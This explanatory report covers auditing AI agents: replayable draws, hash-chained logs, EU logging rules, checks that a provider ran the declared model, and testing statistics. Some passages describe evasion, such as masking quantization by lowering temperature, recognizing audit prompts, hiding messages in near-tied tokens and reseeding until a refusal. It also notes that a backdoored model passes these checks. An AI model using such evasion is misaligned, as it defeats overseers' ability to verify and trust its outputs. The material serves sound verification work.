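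Officials must commit to the key R before the dice roll, because otherwise they could choose a key that picked out the people they wanted to search. Without the dice, they could look for such a key before publishing the commitment. Passengers can't predict who will be searched because they don't know R until the evening.

Educated Guesswork describes a version without a secret. The organizers publish the numbered list of names and the selection program, and announce a source of random values that nobody yet knows or controls. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, uses this method to select members of its nominating committee from a list of volunteers, with random values taken from sources such as lottery results or the last digits of share prices.

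These schemes are consistent with the argument for replay, because they work by making the draw replayable. They meet the paper's condition about recorded randomness without requiring trust in the organization that records it. This could matter for the airline too, because if it chose the seed for each chat itself, it could secretly run a request several times and keep only a run that ended in a refusal. If it had to derive the seed from a committed key and the chat's number, an outsider with access to the model and a deterministic engine could detect the substitution.

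A correctly run draw can still be unfair. Kroll and colleagues also propose technical ways to prevent certain kinds of discrimination, according to The Living Library's summary of their article. Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that the causes of bias often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code, so randomization and constraints set in advance can't rule it out. If the airline's agent refuses more claims from people who write poor English, a committed seed lets an auditor reproduce every refusal but doesn't make the refusals fairer.

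### When there is no ballot to count

Paper ballots and bank confirmations are useful because they come from outside the system being examined. The glossary quoted in NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group* defines a voting audit as checking for "statistical or exact agreement of records from different processes". The best reply to the comparison with elections and accounts is that an AI system may have no such second record, and everything the auditor sees may come from the airline's own software.

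Under the PCAOB standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. An auditor who relies on information the company produced must test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them. More evidence of the same kind doesn't make up for poor quality, so ten reports from the airline's database don't independently confirm any one of them.

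The auditor can compare the airline's log of the refund decision with several outside records. The airport has a record of when the flight left, the passenger may have a copy of the chat, and her bank statement shows whether any money arrived. If the delay in the log differs from the delay in the airport's records, the auditor has found a problem without needing to know anything about the model.

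Other decisions can't be confirmed from outside records. Suppose the airline also lets its agent offer a goodwill voucher to any passenger who "deserves" one, and the policy allows either answer. An auditor can check that the agent received the right facts and stayed within its spending limit, but an altered decision might look as plausible as the original. Here an exact replay would provide evidence that is otherwise hard to get. Giving the passenger a signed receipt at the time would also protect the result from later changes, though it wouldn't show how the agent had reached it.

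A deterministic agent would give the same passenger the same answer every time, but the auditor would still have no outside standard for deciding whether she deserved the voucher. The same difficulty arises when a manager hands out vouchers. Auditors can check many decisions for signs of bias, or ask the airline to replace "deserves" with a testable rule.

An audit therefore doesn't always require replaying the decision. Replay is valuable when the auditor needs to know whether a particular computation produced a particular result and no independent record can settle it. But the auditor can use a good record and the flight data to determine whether the passenger should have received $180.

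### A poor record and a good one

The two logs below describe the same refusal. In the good one, the airline has been testing a new version of the instructions that precede every chat. It calls the old version template 14 and the new one template 15.

| What the auditor needs | Poor log | Good log |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The passenger's message | All the text that the model received, including the instructions and the date |
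| Retrieved material | A note that the agent looked up the flight | A copy of the flight record, with a delay of 240 minutes |
| Tool calls | The names of the tools | Each call with its time, arguments and result |
| Model and settings | The name of the product | The model version, temperature, seed and software version |
| Instructions | Nothing | Template 15, on trial in half of all chats |
| Output | "Refund refused" | The complete reply, which gives the delay as under three hours |
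| Approvals | Nothing | Who approved template 15, when, and for which chats |
| Protection | A database that staff can edit | A hash chain, with copies of its latest hash outside the airline |

The poor log shows that the passenger asked for a refund and didn't get it, but the auditor can't tell whether the agent looked up the wrong flight, received the wrong delay or ignored the right one. The good log shows that the agent looked up the right flight, that the database returned a delay of 240 minutes, and that this figure was in the text passed to the model. The refusal broke the three-hour rule. The auditor can also see that the passenger's first chat used template 14 and the second used template 15, and can search for other passengers who had the same experience.

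The seed and the software version matter mainly for replay, and the auditor can reach the finding about the refusal without them. An airline that wants an exact replay has to record more than the table contains, including the hardware and any engine settings that affect rounding.

Some of the evidence dates from long before the chat. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording events throughout a system's life, from the choice of model and training data through testing and release to monitoring and incidents. Human decisions, such as approvals and waivers, have their own entries. An approval entry includes the person responsible, the reasons, what the approval covers and any conditions. A waiver entry records that someone accepted a departure from the normal controls. All entries carry identifiers for the model, the data and the deployment, so the auditor can put the recorded events that affected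 the refund agent in order of time.

No single organization holds all of this information. The airline knows its own instructions, but the provider knows how it trained the model and may refuse to share the details. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the provider could publish a signed reference to its internal entry with a few harmless fields, such as the version and a hash of the model file. The airline's auditor could then confirm that the two records refer to the same model without seeing the provider's trade secrets.

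Refunds above $500 need another kind of record because an employee has to approve them. TechTarget distinguishes an audit trail, which shows that someone approved a step, from a decision trail, which also shows what evidence the reviewer had, what the AI had done with it, and what the reviewer accepted or changed. If the employee saw only the agent's one-line summary, and the summary gave the wrong delay, the logged approval provides little assurance.

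### How a hash chain exposes changes

A detailed log is less useful if the airline can rewrite it after a complaint. A *hash chain* makes such changes visible by including the hash of each entry in the calculation of the next. In the software that Ojewale and colleagues wrote as a demonstration, the rule is

hₙ = SHA-256(entry n together with hₙ₋₁),

and a fixed word takes the place of the previous hash for the first entry.

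A toy version shows how this works. Each new fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the number in the entry and dividing by 97. The starting value is 1. The airline's three entries are the delay in minutes, the ticket price and the amount refunded. Later, someone at the airline changes the delay from 240 minutes to 140 to make the refusal look correct.

| Entry | Original number | Original fingerprint | Number after the edit | Correct fingerprint after the edit |
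|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 240 | 53 | 140 | 50 |
| Price | 180 | 66 | 180 | 45 |
| Refund | 0 | 74 | 0 | 24 |

If the employee changes only the delay, the auditor's recalculation gives 50 where the log has 53. If the employee also changes 53 to 50, the mismatch moves to the price entry, where the auditor now gets 45 and the log has 66. To hide even a small edit, the employee has to replace every later fingerprint. In the toy version, the employee could also easily find a false delay with the same fingerprint as the true one, such as 337 minutes, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

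An employee who controls the whole log can still recalculate all the fingerprints and store 50, 45 and 24, which makes the altered chain consistent. Only someone who has kept a copy of the original final value, 74, can then detect the change. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because the first two entries already form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues say that recomputing the chain can confirm that nobody has shortened it, but detecting a deletion at the end requires a copy of the latest hash kept outside the log. They do suggest registering hashes with an outside timestamping service. If the airline did so every evening, its staff could secretly change only the entries made since the last registration.

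A hash chain also can't detect an entry that was false from the start. If the airline's software wrongly records a delay of 140 minutes at the time of the chat, every fingerprint will still be correct. The auditor has to check a sample of logged delays against the airport's data, and the number of logged refunds against the bank's payments in case some chats never reached the log. Ordinary auditing has similar limits. IFAC's standard allows auditors to accept records as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them, and warns that an audit may fail to detect a forgery if several people collude in it.

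*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a hazard-analysis tool that uses language models to list ways a system, such as an infusion pump, could become dangerous. Its developers rely on a hash trail because they can't promise identical output. In one test, the tool analysed its own design without any added governing principles. Three runs at a temperature of zero listed an average of 143 unsafe actions, with a standard deviation of 26. The runs used different seeds, but a seed shouldn't affect the output at a temperature of zero.

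For each run, the tool stores the model, temperature, seed, software version and full command, along with hashes of the system description and the principles that govern the analysis. It also logs the time of each model call and the length and hash of the prompt and response. An engineer can use this record to repeat the procedure, though the new run may produce a different list of hazards.

By default, the tool keeps only hashes of prompts and responses, which protects confidential information but prevents an auditor from reading what the model wrote. The hash is useful only if someone else has kept the text. The airline could store the full chats separately, under stricter access rules, and put their hashes in the chain. Ojewale and colleagues recommend something similar for live systems, but warn that logs can be used to watch users and workers.

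### What EU law requires companies to log

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Ojewale and colleagues, this is meant to let regulators verify whether a system operated according to its intended purpose and the company's legal obligations. Article 19 requires providers, which develop the systems or market them under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Other laws can change these periods.

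The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the text adopted that year set later start dates for its rules on high-risk systems. Most were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in certain products already covered by EU safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates, so a company can't tell from the 2024 text alone when its logging duties begin.

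None of the three articles requires a company to be able to reproduce an output, so a probabilistic system can meet the logging duties if it records the right events. But the duties may not apply to the airline. The high-risk areas that Verma and colleagues list include critical infrastructure, policing, health care, education and employment. These would cover an agent that screens job applicants but probably not one that handles refunds. Even where the duties apply, a company that keeps its logs for only six months may have no records to show someone who complains after seven.

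### Showing what happened and showing why

The good log shows that the agent had the right delay and refused anyway, and that the first chat used template 14 and the second used template 15. An auditor might suspect that the new instructions caused the refusal, but can't confirm this from the log. Ojewale and colleagues likewise note that audit trails in general establish the order of events without showing that one event caused another.

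To investigate the cause, the auditor needs to run an experiment. Suppose the auditor runs the passenger's request 100 times with each template and keeps everything else the same. The agent refuses twice with template 14 and 45 times with template 15. This is strong evidence that the new instructions make wrongful refusals more common, and at these rates they account for about 43 of the 45. But the agent sometimes refused under the old instructions too, so the auditor can't be certain that the new ones caused the passenger's refusal.

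Exact replay is useful here, as it is in regression tests, because the auditor can rerun the refusal with one sentence of the instructions changed. But the comparison covers only one series of random draws, and a different seed might give a different answer. The auditor would want to repeat the comparison with many seeds before concluding that the sentence caused the refusal.

An auditor can't rely on the agent's stated reasons alone. The PCAOB doesn't accept answers from a company's staff as sufficient evidence by themselves, and a model's written reasoning can be wrong about what led to its answer. If the agent wrongly wrote at the time that the delay was under three hours, the log shows that it wrote this, but not that it made the mistake before deciding to refuse.

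The flight record and the three-hour rule are enough to get the passenger her $180 back, so she doesn't have to wait for an explanation. The airline still needs an explanation before it can decide whether withdrawing template 15 would fix the problem.

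## Checking that the declared model produced the output

The airline's log lists a model version for the reply that refused the passenger's refund, but the entry doesn't prove that this version ran. To save money, the provider might have run a smaller model or stored the declared model's weights in fewer bits, which is called quantization. It might also have run the declared model with an unnoticed fault. A different reply on a rerun wouldn't prove any of these, because rounding differences alone can change the words.

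An auditor could check the output with one exact comparison if the engine were deterministic and the hardware identical, but providers use many kinds of hardware and software. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how far a reply departs from what a trusted copy of the model would have produced, and compares that with how far honest runs depart. The paper cites tests of companies that host the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' tool calls were only 61 to 72% similar to those of a reference version.

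### How Token-DiFR scores a reply

Suppose the airline's provider runs a model with public weights and discloses its settings and seed. To use the Token-DiFR method, the auditor loads the same weights on a trusted machine and feeds in the passenger's request together with the provider's whole reply. In one pass, the trusted copy computes the logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) for every position in the reply. This is faster than generating the reply again, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel. One differing token also doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison, because the trusted copy always continues from the provider's text.

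The auditor then has to repeat the random draw. Many engines sample by adding Gumbel noise, which consists of random numbers from a particular skewed distribution. The software multiplies each token's noise by the temperature, adds the result to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. This gives every token the same chance as an ordinary random draw would. The seed fixes the noise, so the auditor can regenerate it and find t̂, the token that the trusted copy would have picked. If the provider's reply has the token t* at that position, the margin is

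δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*]),

where ℓ is a token's logit on the trusted copy, g is its noise and T is the temperature. The margin is zero if the two tokens are the same. Otherwise it measures how clearly the trusted copy preferred its own choice.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the logits are 2.0 for "approve" and 1.6 for "deny", which gives probabilities of about 60% and 40%. The seed produces noise of 0.30 for "approve" and 0.75 for "deny". The totals are 2.30 and 2.35, so the trusted copy outputs "deny". If the provider returns "approve", the margin is 0.05, and rounding could explain it. For example, logits of 2.04 and 1.58 on the provider's machine would make "approve" win. If the noise were instead −0.20 and 1.70, the totals would be 1.80 and 3.30. A reply of "approve" would then have a margin of 1.50, which rounding rarely produces.

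Even honest runs occasionally produce large margins. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, about one token in 10,000 had a margin above 1.9. When Karvonen and colleagues stored each of the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16, about one token in 100 had a margin above 1.0. The auditor therefore averages the margins over many tokens. Samplers often exclude unlikely tokens, and a token that the trusted copy excludes would have an infinite margin, so the method caps each margin before averaging. To set the threshold, the auditor collects averages from runs known to be honest and picks a value that few of them exceed.

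### How many tokens an auditor needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models on 2,000 prompts and report that over 98% of tokens matched between provider and checker when both used the same seed. The shared seed accounts for only part of that agreement, because models often assign nearly all the probability to a single next token. With the wrong seed, 76% of Llama's tokens still matched.

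A better measure is the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from a faulty set-up has a higher score than one from an honest set-up, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives the AUC of Token-DiFR on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. The 8-bit cache is a milder form of compression that affects only the stored results for earlier tokens.

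| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

With 300 tokens, perhaps a page of text, the method detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. But an auditor needs a very low rate of false alarms before accusing a provider. When Karvonen and colleagues counted only thresholds that wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest batches, the AUC at 300 tokens fell to 0.977, and it took 1,000 tokens to reach 1.000. A short refusal may contain too few tokens to test on its own, so the auditor would have to pool many replies, and the result would apply to the batch as a whole.

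Different hardware makes small faults harder to detect. When the honest runs for Qwen3-30B-A3B came from two generations of Nvidia GPU, the A100 and the H200, they varied more, and the usual average could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1. If the auditor used the same GPU type, configuration and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

Software can matter even more than hardware. An honest run of the same model in a different engine matched the trusted copy on 95% of tokens, while the run with the 8-bit cache matched on 96%. Karvonen and colleagues left that engine out of their main comparison because accepting its differences as harmless would have meant accepting the compression too. They say it's up to the user which differences are acceptable. An auditor should make that decision before seeing the provider's scores and include it in the audit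 criteria.

Any tolerance for rounding differences also lets a dishonest provider make small changes undetected, for example to hide a message in its choices between nearly tied tokens. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) avoids the tolerance by reproducing the rounding exactly. If the provider records enough about how it ran the computation, software can imitate several types of Nvidia GPU, and the accumulated rounding errors become a signature of the set-up that produced them.

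### An audit of five hosting companies

At a temperature of zero there is no random draw, so an auditor can use Token-DiFR without a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that sold access to Llama 3.1 8B this way, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's score was close to the uncompressed model's, and Silicon Flow's was close to that of an 8-bit version, which Silicon Flow advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had higher scores.

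Those higher scores don't show that the three companies had degraded the model. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The airline's auditor could also mistake a template difference for a degraded model by checking a reply generated with template 15 against a trusted copy running template 14.

If an audit checks only outputs generated at a temperature of zero, a company could pass it by running the full model only when a customer requests that setting. To check ordinary traffic, the auditor needs the seeds and the exact sampling procedure. Karvonen and colleagues want hosting companies to agree on a standard sampling procedure, since the sampling code is usually only a few dozen lines long.

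### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

An auditor learns almost nothing about the computation from a matching token. The model's internal numbers, called activations, differ slightly even when the token is the same, so they reveal compression much sooner. Sending all of them would take too much data, because there are often more than 4,000 for each token.

Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses activations into short fingerprints. The provider and the auditor use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P. The provider multiplies its activations a by P to get a fingerprint, f = Pa, which may contain 2 to 32 numbers. The auditor computes f̂ = Pâ from the trusted copy's activations â and measures the distance ‖f − f̂‖. Random projections like this roughly preserve distances, so activations that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart.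 On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. The fingerprints took 25 to 75% less data than those of TOPLOC, an earlier method.

Unlike Token-DiFR, the fingerprints can't verify sampling. If an employee of the provider writes the refusal by hand, the provider can still run the declared model over the finished text, record the activations and submit perfect fingerprints. These prove that the declared model processed the text, but not that it generated it. In tests where the provider had sampled with the wrong seed, the fingerprints detected the error no better than chance when false alarms had to stay below 1%.

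A provider that only wants to save money gains nothing from this trick, because it still has to run the full model. The trick would suit someone who wanted to change a particular decision. Token-DiFR offers some protection against this, because the invented words would seldom match the seeded draws, though a provider that picks its own seeds could keep trying new ones until it got a refusal.

### Tests that need only the text

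If the airline buys access to a commercial model with secret weights, its auditor can't run a trusted copy. The auditor can instead collect many answers from the service and use *model equality testing* to check whether they plausibly come from the same distribution as a reference model's answers. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, the test detected a range of distortions with a median power of 77.4%, using an average of ten samples per prompt. Power is the probability that a test detects a distortion that is present.

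This was the only check on providers in the survey that a customer can run alone, but it needs samples from the reference weights. With a closed model, the customer can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones, which may reveal a change but can't show that the provider ran the declared model in the first place. The check also can't detect overcharging for hidden reasoning.

How well a check works depends heavily on the model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple classifier using short strings of characters detected 4-bit compression of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with an AUC of 1.00. On the 8-billion-parameter version, its AUC was 0.53, close to guessing.

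An auditor without the model's weights may still have access to a service it trusts, such as the developer's own. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares one-token answers from that service with those from the service being audited, using at most a few hundred tokens per audit. It also describes how a provider might defeat such a test, either by recognizing published audit prompts and sending only those to the genuine model, or by training a cheap model to imitate the genuine model's distribution of answers.

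A provider can easily evade even a test that uses the weights if the test measures only an average. One simple test measures how improbable the reply's tokens are, on average, according to the trusted copy. Compression makes the tokens slightly more improbable, but Karvonen and colleagues found that a provider can cancel this out by lowering the temperature a little. Detection based on the average then fell almost to chance, while Token-DiFR still worked because it checked each token against a known random draw.

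### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data it used. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, which stay secret. With each reply, it can then supply a proof that the reply came from those weights, and anyone can check the proof. The check doesn't depend on a statistical threshold or on trusting the provider.

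The main obstacle to proving cryptographically that the declared model produced an output has been the time it takes. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster scheme that commits to a whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds. However, the scheme replaces cryptographic assumptions with weaker ones about how well different models' internal values can be told apart.

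Full proofs have also become much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on a model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one high-end GPU. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving still takes about 72 times as much work per GPU as serving the model normally, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested.

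The auditor also needs to know what a proof covers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most probable continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short passes as if it were complete.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole reply, including the sampling and the stopping rule. For a 32-billion-parameter model and 4,096 tokens, the proof takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they verify. They aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

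Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because an exact proof needs an exactly defined computation. This produces a slightly different model. In Solberg's test, the whole-number version and the ordinary 16-bit version had the same most probable token at 86.3% of positions. The airline's provider would therefore have to serve customers with the whole-number version. If it served the ordinary version and ran its proofs on the other, the auditor would learn little about the passenger's refusal.

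*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by proving randomly chosen pieces of the ordinary computation, each within a tolerance for rounding. Under the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. An auditor can ask for stricter limits, but this requires more resources.

A faster alternative is a chip with a secure enclave, a sealed area that signs a statement of which software ran inside it. This slows one common GPU by about 20%, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

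### Checking a few thousand requests at random

An auditor can use a very resource-intensive check if only a few requests need checking. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) assume in *IMMACULATE* that a provider cheats to save money, and that this is worthwhile only if it cheats on a good share of requests, which they set at 10% or more.

The provider first commits to the full-precision version of its model. As it serves each request, it stores a small record of the logits and sends the customer a commitment to them, so the provider can't change the record later. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's, and after receiving a reply, reveals itself and demands a proof. The provider must then recompute the reply with the full-precision model, forcing the model to make the same choices at every step, and prove how far the stored logits were from the recomputed ones.

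Rounding seldom produces a large gap in an honest run. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the resulting probabilities differed by more than 0.1 at 0.017% of steps in honest runs, 1.7% when the provider used 8-bit arithmetic, and 11% when it substituted an 8-billion-parameter model. The auditor flags a reply that has too many large gaps.

The test for a single reply can be weak. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the test catches only 1% of the dishonest replies but never flags an honest one. Each audited request then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of exposing the provider. The probability that N audits all miss is 0.999ᴺ, so for 95% confidence the auditor needs

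N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000.

The formula doesn't include the total number of requests, so about 3,000 audits are enough whether the service handles a million requests a day or a billion. In the experiments, the test caught at least 1.3% of replies that used 8-bit arithmetic and at least 42% of replies from a substituted model. At a 42% detection rate, about 70 audits would be enough.

Real tests sometimes flag honest replies. Guo and colleagues estimate that they flag fewer than one in 100,000, but this is an extrapolation, since none of the honest replies in their experiments was flagged. Even at that rate, an honest provider would have up to a 3% chance of being falsely accused over 3,000 audits. They therefore reject a provider only if four or more replies are flagged in a day, which gives an honest provider less than a one in ten million chance of rejection on any day. If the test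 detects 1% of dishonest replies, a provider that cheats on 10% of requests has at least a 30% chance of being caught each day. If the days are independent, its chance of going a month without being caught is below 1 in 40,000.

Keeping the records slows the service by 1% or less, but proving that the declared model produced an audited reply takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the reply. The prototype ran the proving step inside a secure enclave on an ordinary processor, so trusting its results still requires trusting the processor's manufacturer. A fully cryptographic version would require more computation.

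The savings depend on the provider's motive. If the provider cheated on only 1% of requests, the auditor would need about 30,000 audits. If it tampered only with the reply about one passenger's refund, random checks would almost certainly miss it. The auditor would have to demand a proof for that reply before the provider deleted the stored logits.

### Three faults that nobody intended

A service can also run the wrong computation by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's replies worse in August and early September 2025. The company says that it never lowers quality to cope with demand and that the faults alone caused the decline.

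On 5 August, the company's systems began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users who reached a wrong server were likely to return to it with their next message, so some had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

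On 25 August, engineers introduced a configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some got code with obvious syntax errors.

A repair exposed the remaining fault. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, and they added a workaround. The cause was that parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens as most probable. In late August 2025, the engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. That method could return completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request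 and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

Users began to complain in early August, but the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August. It deployed a fix for the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished installing it on all platforms two weeks later. Engineers removed the other two faults between 2 and 12 September.

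The company's evaluations had missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches a good answer. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules, which protected users, also limited when engineers could read conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't see many of the failures they needed to reproduce.

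Comparing tokens with a trusted copy could help with both problems. Software can calculate the margins without anyone reading the conversation, and a wrongly chosen token has a large margin even if the final answer is fine. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault in which the sampler ignored the probabilities for 1% of tokens and picked between the two leading candidates with equal chance. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed hardware, averaging the margins as usual missed this fault, but counting only the very largest margins detected it with 10,000 tokens.

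### A correct computation can give a wrong answer

If the provider proves that it ran the declared model, with the declared settings, on the text in the airline's log, the auditor can rule out a substituted model and a faulty server. The refusal still breaks the three-hour rule, and the mistake came from the declared model itself.

The proof would be equally valid if the database had supplied a false delay. Song states that FlashProve-Next does not guarantee the truth of information from outside tools. None of these methods tests whether a model is safe. A model with a backdoor would pass every check if it was the model the provider had declared.

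These checks let an auditor use evidence that others have gathered about the model. The report of *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that proving which version is running would show whether it is the one third parties evaluated or a modified one to which their results no longer apply. If someone had measured how often the declared model wrongly refuses refunds, the airline's auditor could then check whether that measurement was good enough to rely on.

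## What repeated testing can and cannot promise

Suppose someone tests the airline's declared model on 1,000 refund requests, picked at random from past traffic, and it decides every one correctly. This supports the claim, with a stated level of confidence, that the model fails at most a certain share of the time, but it doesn't show that the model never fails.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the agent decides a randomly chosen request wrongly. If the requests are independent, the probability that n of them produce no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, a clean test of 1,000 requests would be a freak event, with a chance of about 4 in 100,000, so the auditor can dismiss that rate. At 0.1%, a clean test has a 37% chance, so the auditor can't. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test has a chance of exactly 5%:

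(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes n independent test runs without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3%. If the agent then handles a million requests a day, the test result is consistent with anywhere from zero to 3,000 wrong decisions a day.

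More generally, after n clean tests, the next m uses could contain about 3m/n failures. Reducing that number to three requires as many tests as uses.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one such test in twenty would come out clean. The probability that the rate is below 0.3% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the test. For 99% confidence, the auditor has to replace the 3 with 4.6.

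One error in the 1,000 requests raises the bound from 0.30% to about 0.47%. If the developer corrects that error and runs the same requests again, a clean result doesn't restore the 0.30% bound, because the developer has adjusted the agent to those requests. The auditor needs new requests. Repeating the test with fresh requests until a run comes out clean doesn't restore the bound either. If the true error rate is 0.3%, a developer who can run the test 14 times has a better than even chance of getting a clean run to show the auditor.

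### Small errors in long tasks

To settle a refund, the agent has to read the message, find the booking, look up the flight, apply the rule and send the payment. If each step fails independently with probability p, and any error spoils the result, a task of k steps succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
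| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real steps aren't independent. An agent may notice a failed lookup and repeat it, so the error does no harm. Errors can also cluster. If a database outage ruins every step of one task in a thousand, the error rate per step is 0.1%, but 99.9% of tasks are free of errors. If errors rarely fall in the same task, they can spoil more tasks than the table shows. The share of spoiled tasks can't exceed the sum of the risks of each step, so 100 steps with a 0.1% risk each can spoil at most 10% of tasks, which is close to the table's figure. But with a 1% risk each, the sum is 100%, and errors that never fell in the same task would spoil every task instead of 63% of them.

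An auditor who wants 95% confidence that no more than 1% of 100-step tasks fail could try to show that each step fails at most 0.01% of the time. That takes about 30,000 steps without a failure. Testing 300 whole tasks takes the same number of steps but requires no assumption about how one step affects the next.

### Repeating one request and sampling many

The 1,000 requests in the airline's test were all different. Running one passenger's message 1,000 times would show only how often the agent fails on that message. An agent that gets every codeshare flight wrong would pass if the airline itself had operated that passenger's flight. On a deterministic engine with a fixed seed, the repeats would show even less, since every run would produce the same output.

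Let q be the chance of failure on one message. The airline's overall error rate is the average of q over all the messages passengers send. An auditor who knows q for a single message, even very precisely, knows almost nothing about that average.

Sampling many messages once each does not show whether a message that failed would fail again. An overall failure rate of 0.3% could mean that three messages in a thousand always fail, or that every message fails in three of a thousand attempts. A passenger who resends her request after a wrongful refusal would almost certainly succeed in the second case but never in the first.

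An auditor with a fixed number of runs can estimate the overall failure rate more precisely by testing new messages than by repeating old ones. If 5% of messages always fail and the rest never do, testing 100 messages ten times each gives an estimate with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Testing 1,000 messages once each reduces it to 0.7. Repeats are useful for finding messages where the answer depends on chance.

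### How often refusals flip

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four small open models 876 harmful requests from two standard collections. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1, for a total of 70,080 answers. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

The label changed at least once in the 20 runs for 18 to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Higher temperatures made this more common. Across the five seeds, the label changed on an average of 7.8% of requests at a temperature of 0 and 19.4% at a temperature of 1. Most of the instability was in areas where it isn't obvious what the model should do. Larsen classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agreed. By that definition, 89% of the 112 copyright-related requests were unstable,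 but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

Some of these flips have little to do with safety. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests that flipped fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The labelling model was also inconsistent. At a temperature of zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical answers with all five seeds for 154 requests, but for 9 of those requests the labelling model did not give all five answers the same label.

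Larsen then tested how far a single answer can be trusted. For Llama 3.1 8B, one randomly chosen answer had the same label as the majority of all 20 on 92.5% of requests. When a single answer was compared only with the majority across the five seeds at the same temperature, agreement was 98.7% at a temperature of zero and 90.3% at 1. Larsen therefore recommends one answer per request at a temperature of zero, three at low temperatures, and more at higher ones, where three answers agreed with the majority only about 95% of the time. For tests that mix temperatures, Larsen recommends ten.

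These numbers are meant to find the majority label, which isn't always what an auditor needs. If a model complies with a dangerous request one time in five, its majority label is "refuse". Three samples would miss the compliance 51% of the time, and ten would miss it 11% of the time. One answer at a temperature of zero is enough only if the model will also run at zero for its users, since a fixed output can hide rare failures.

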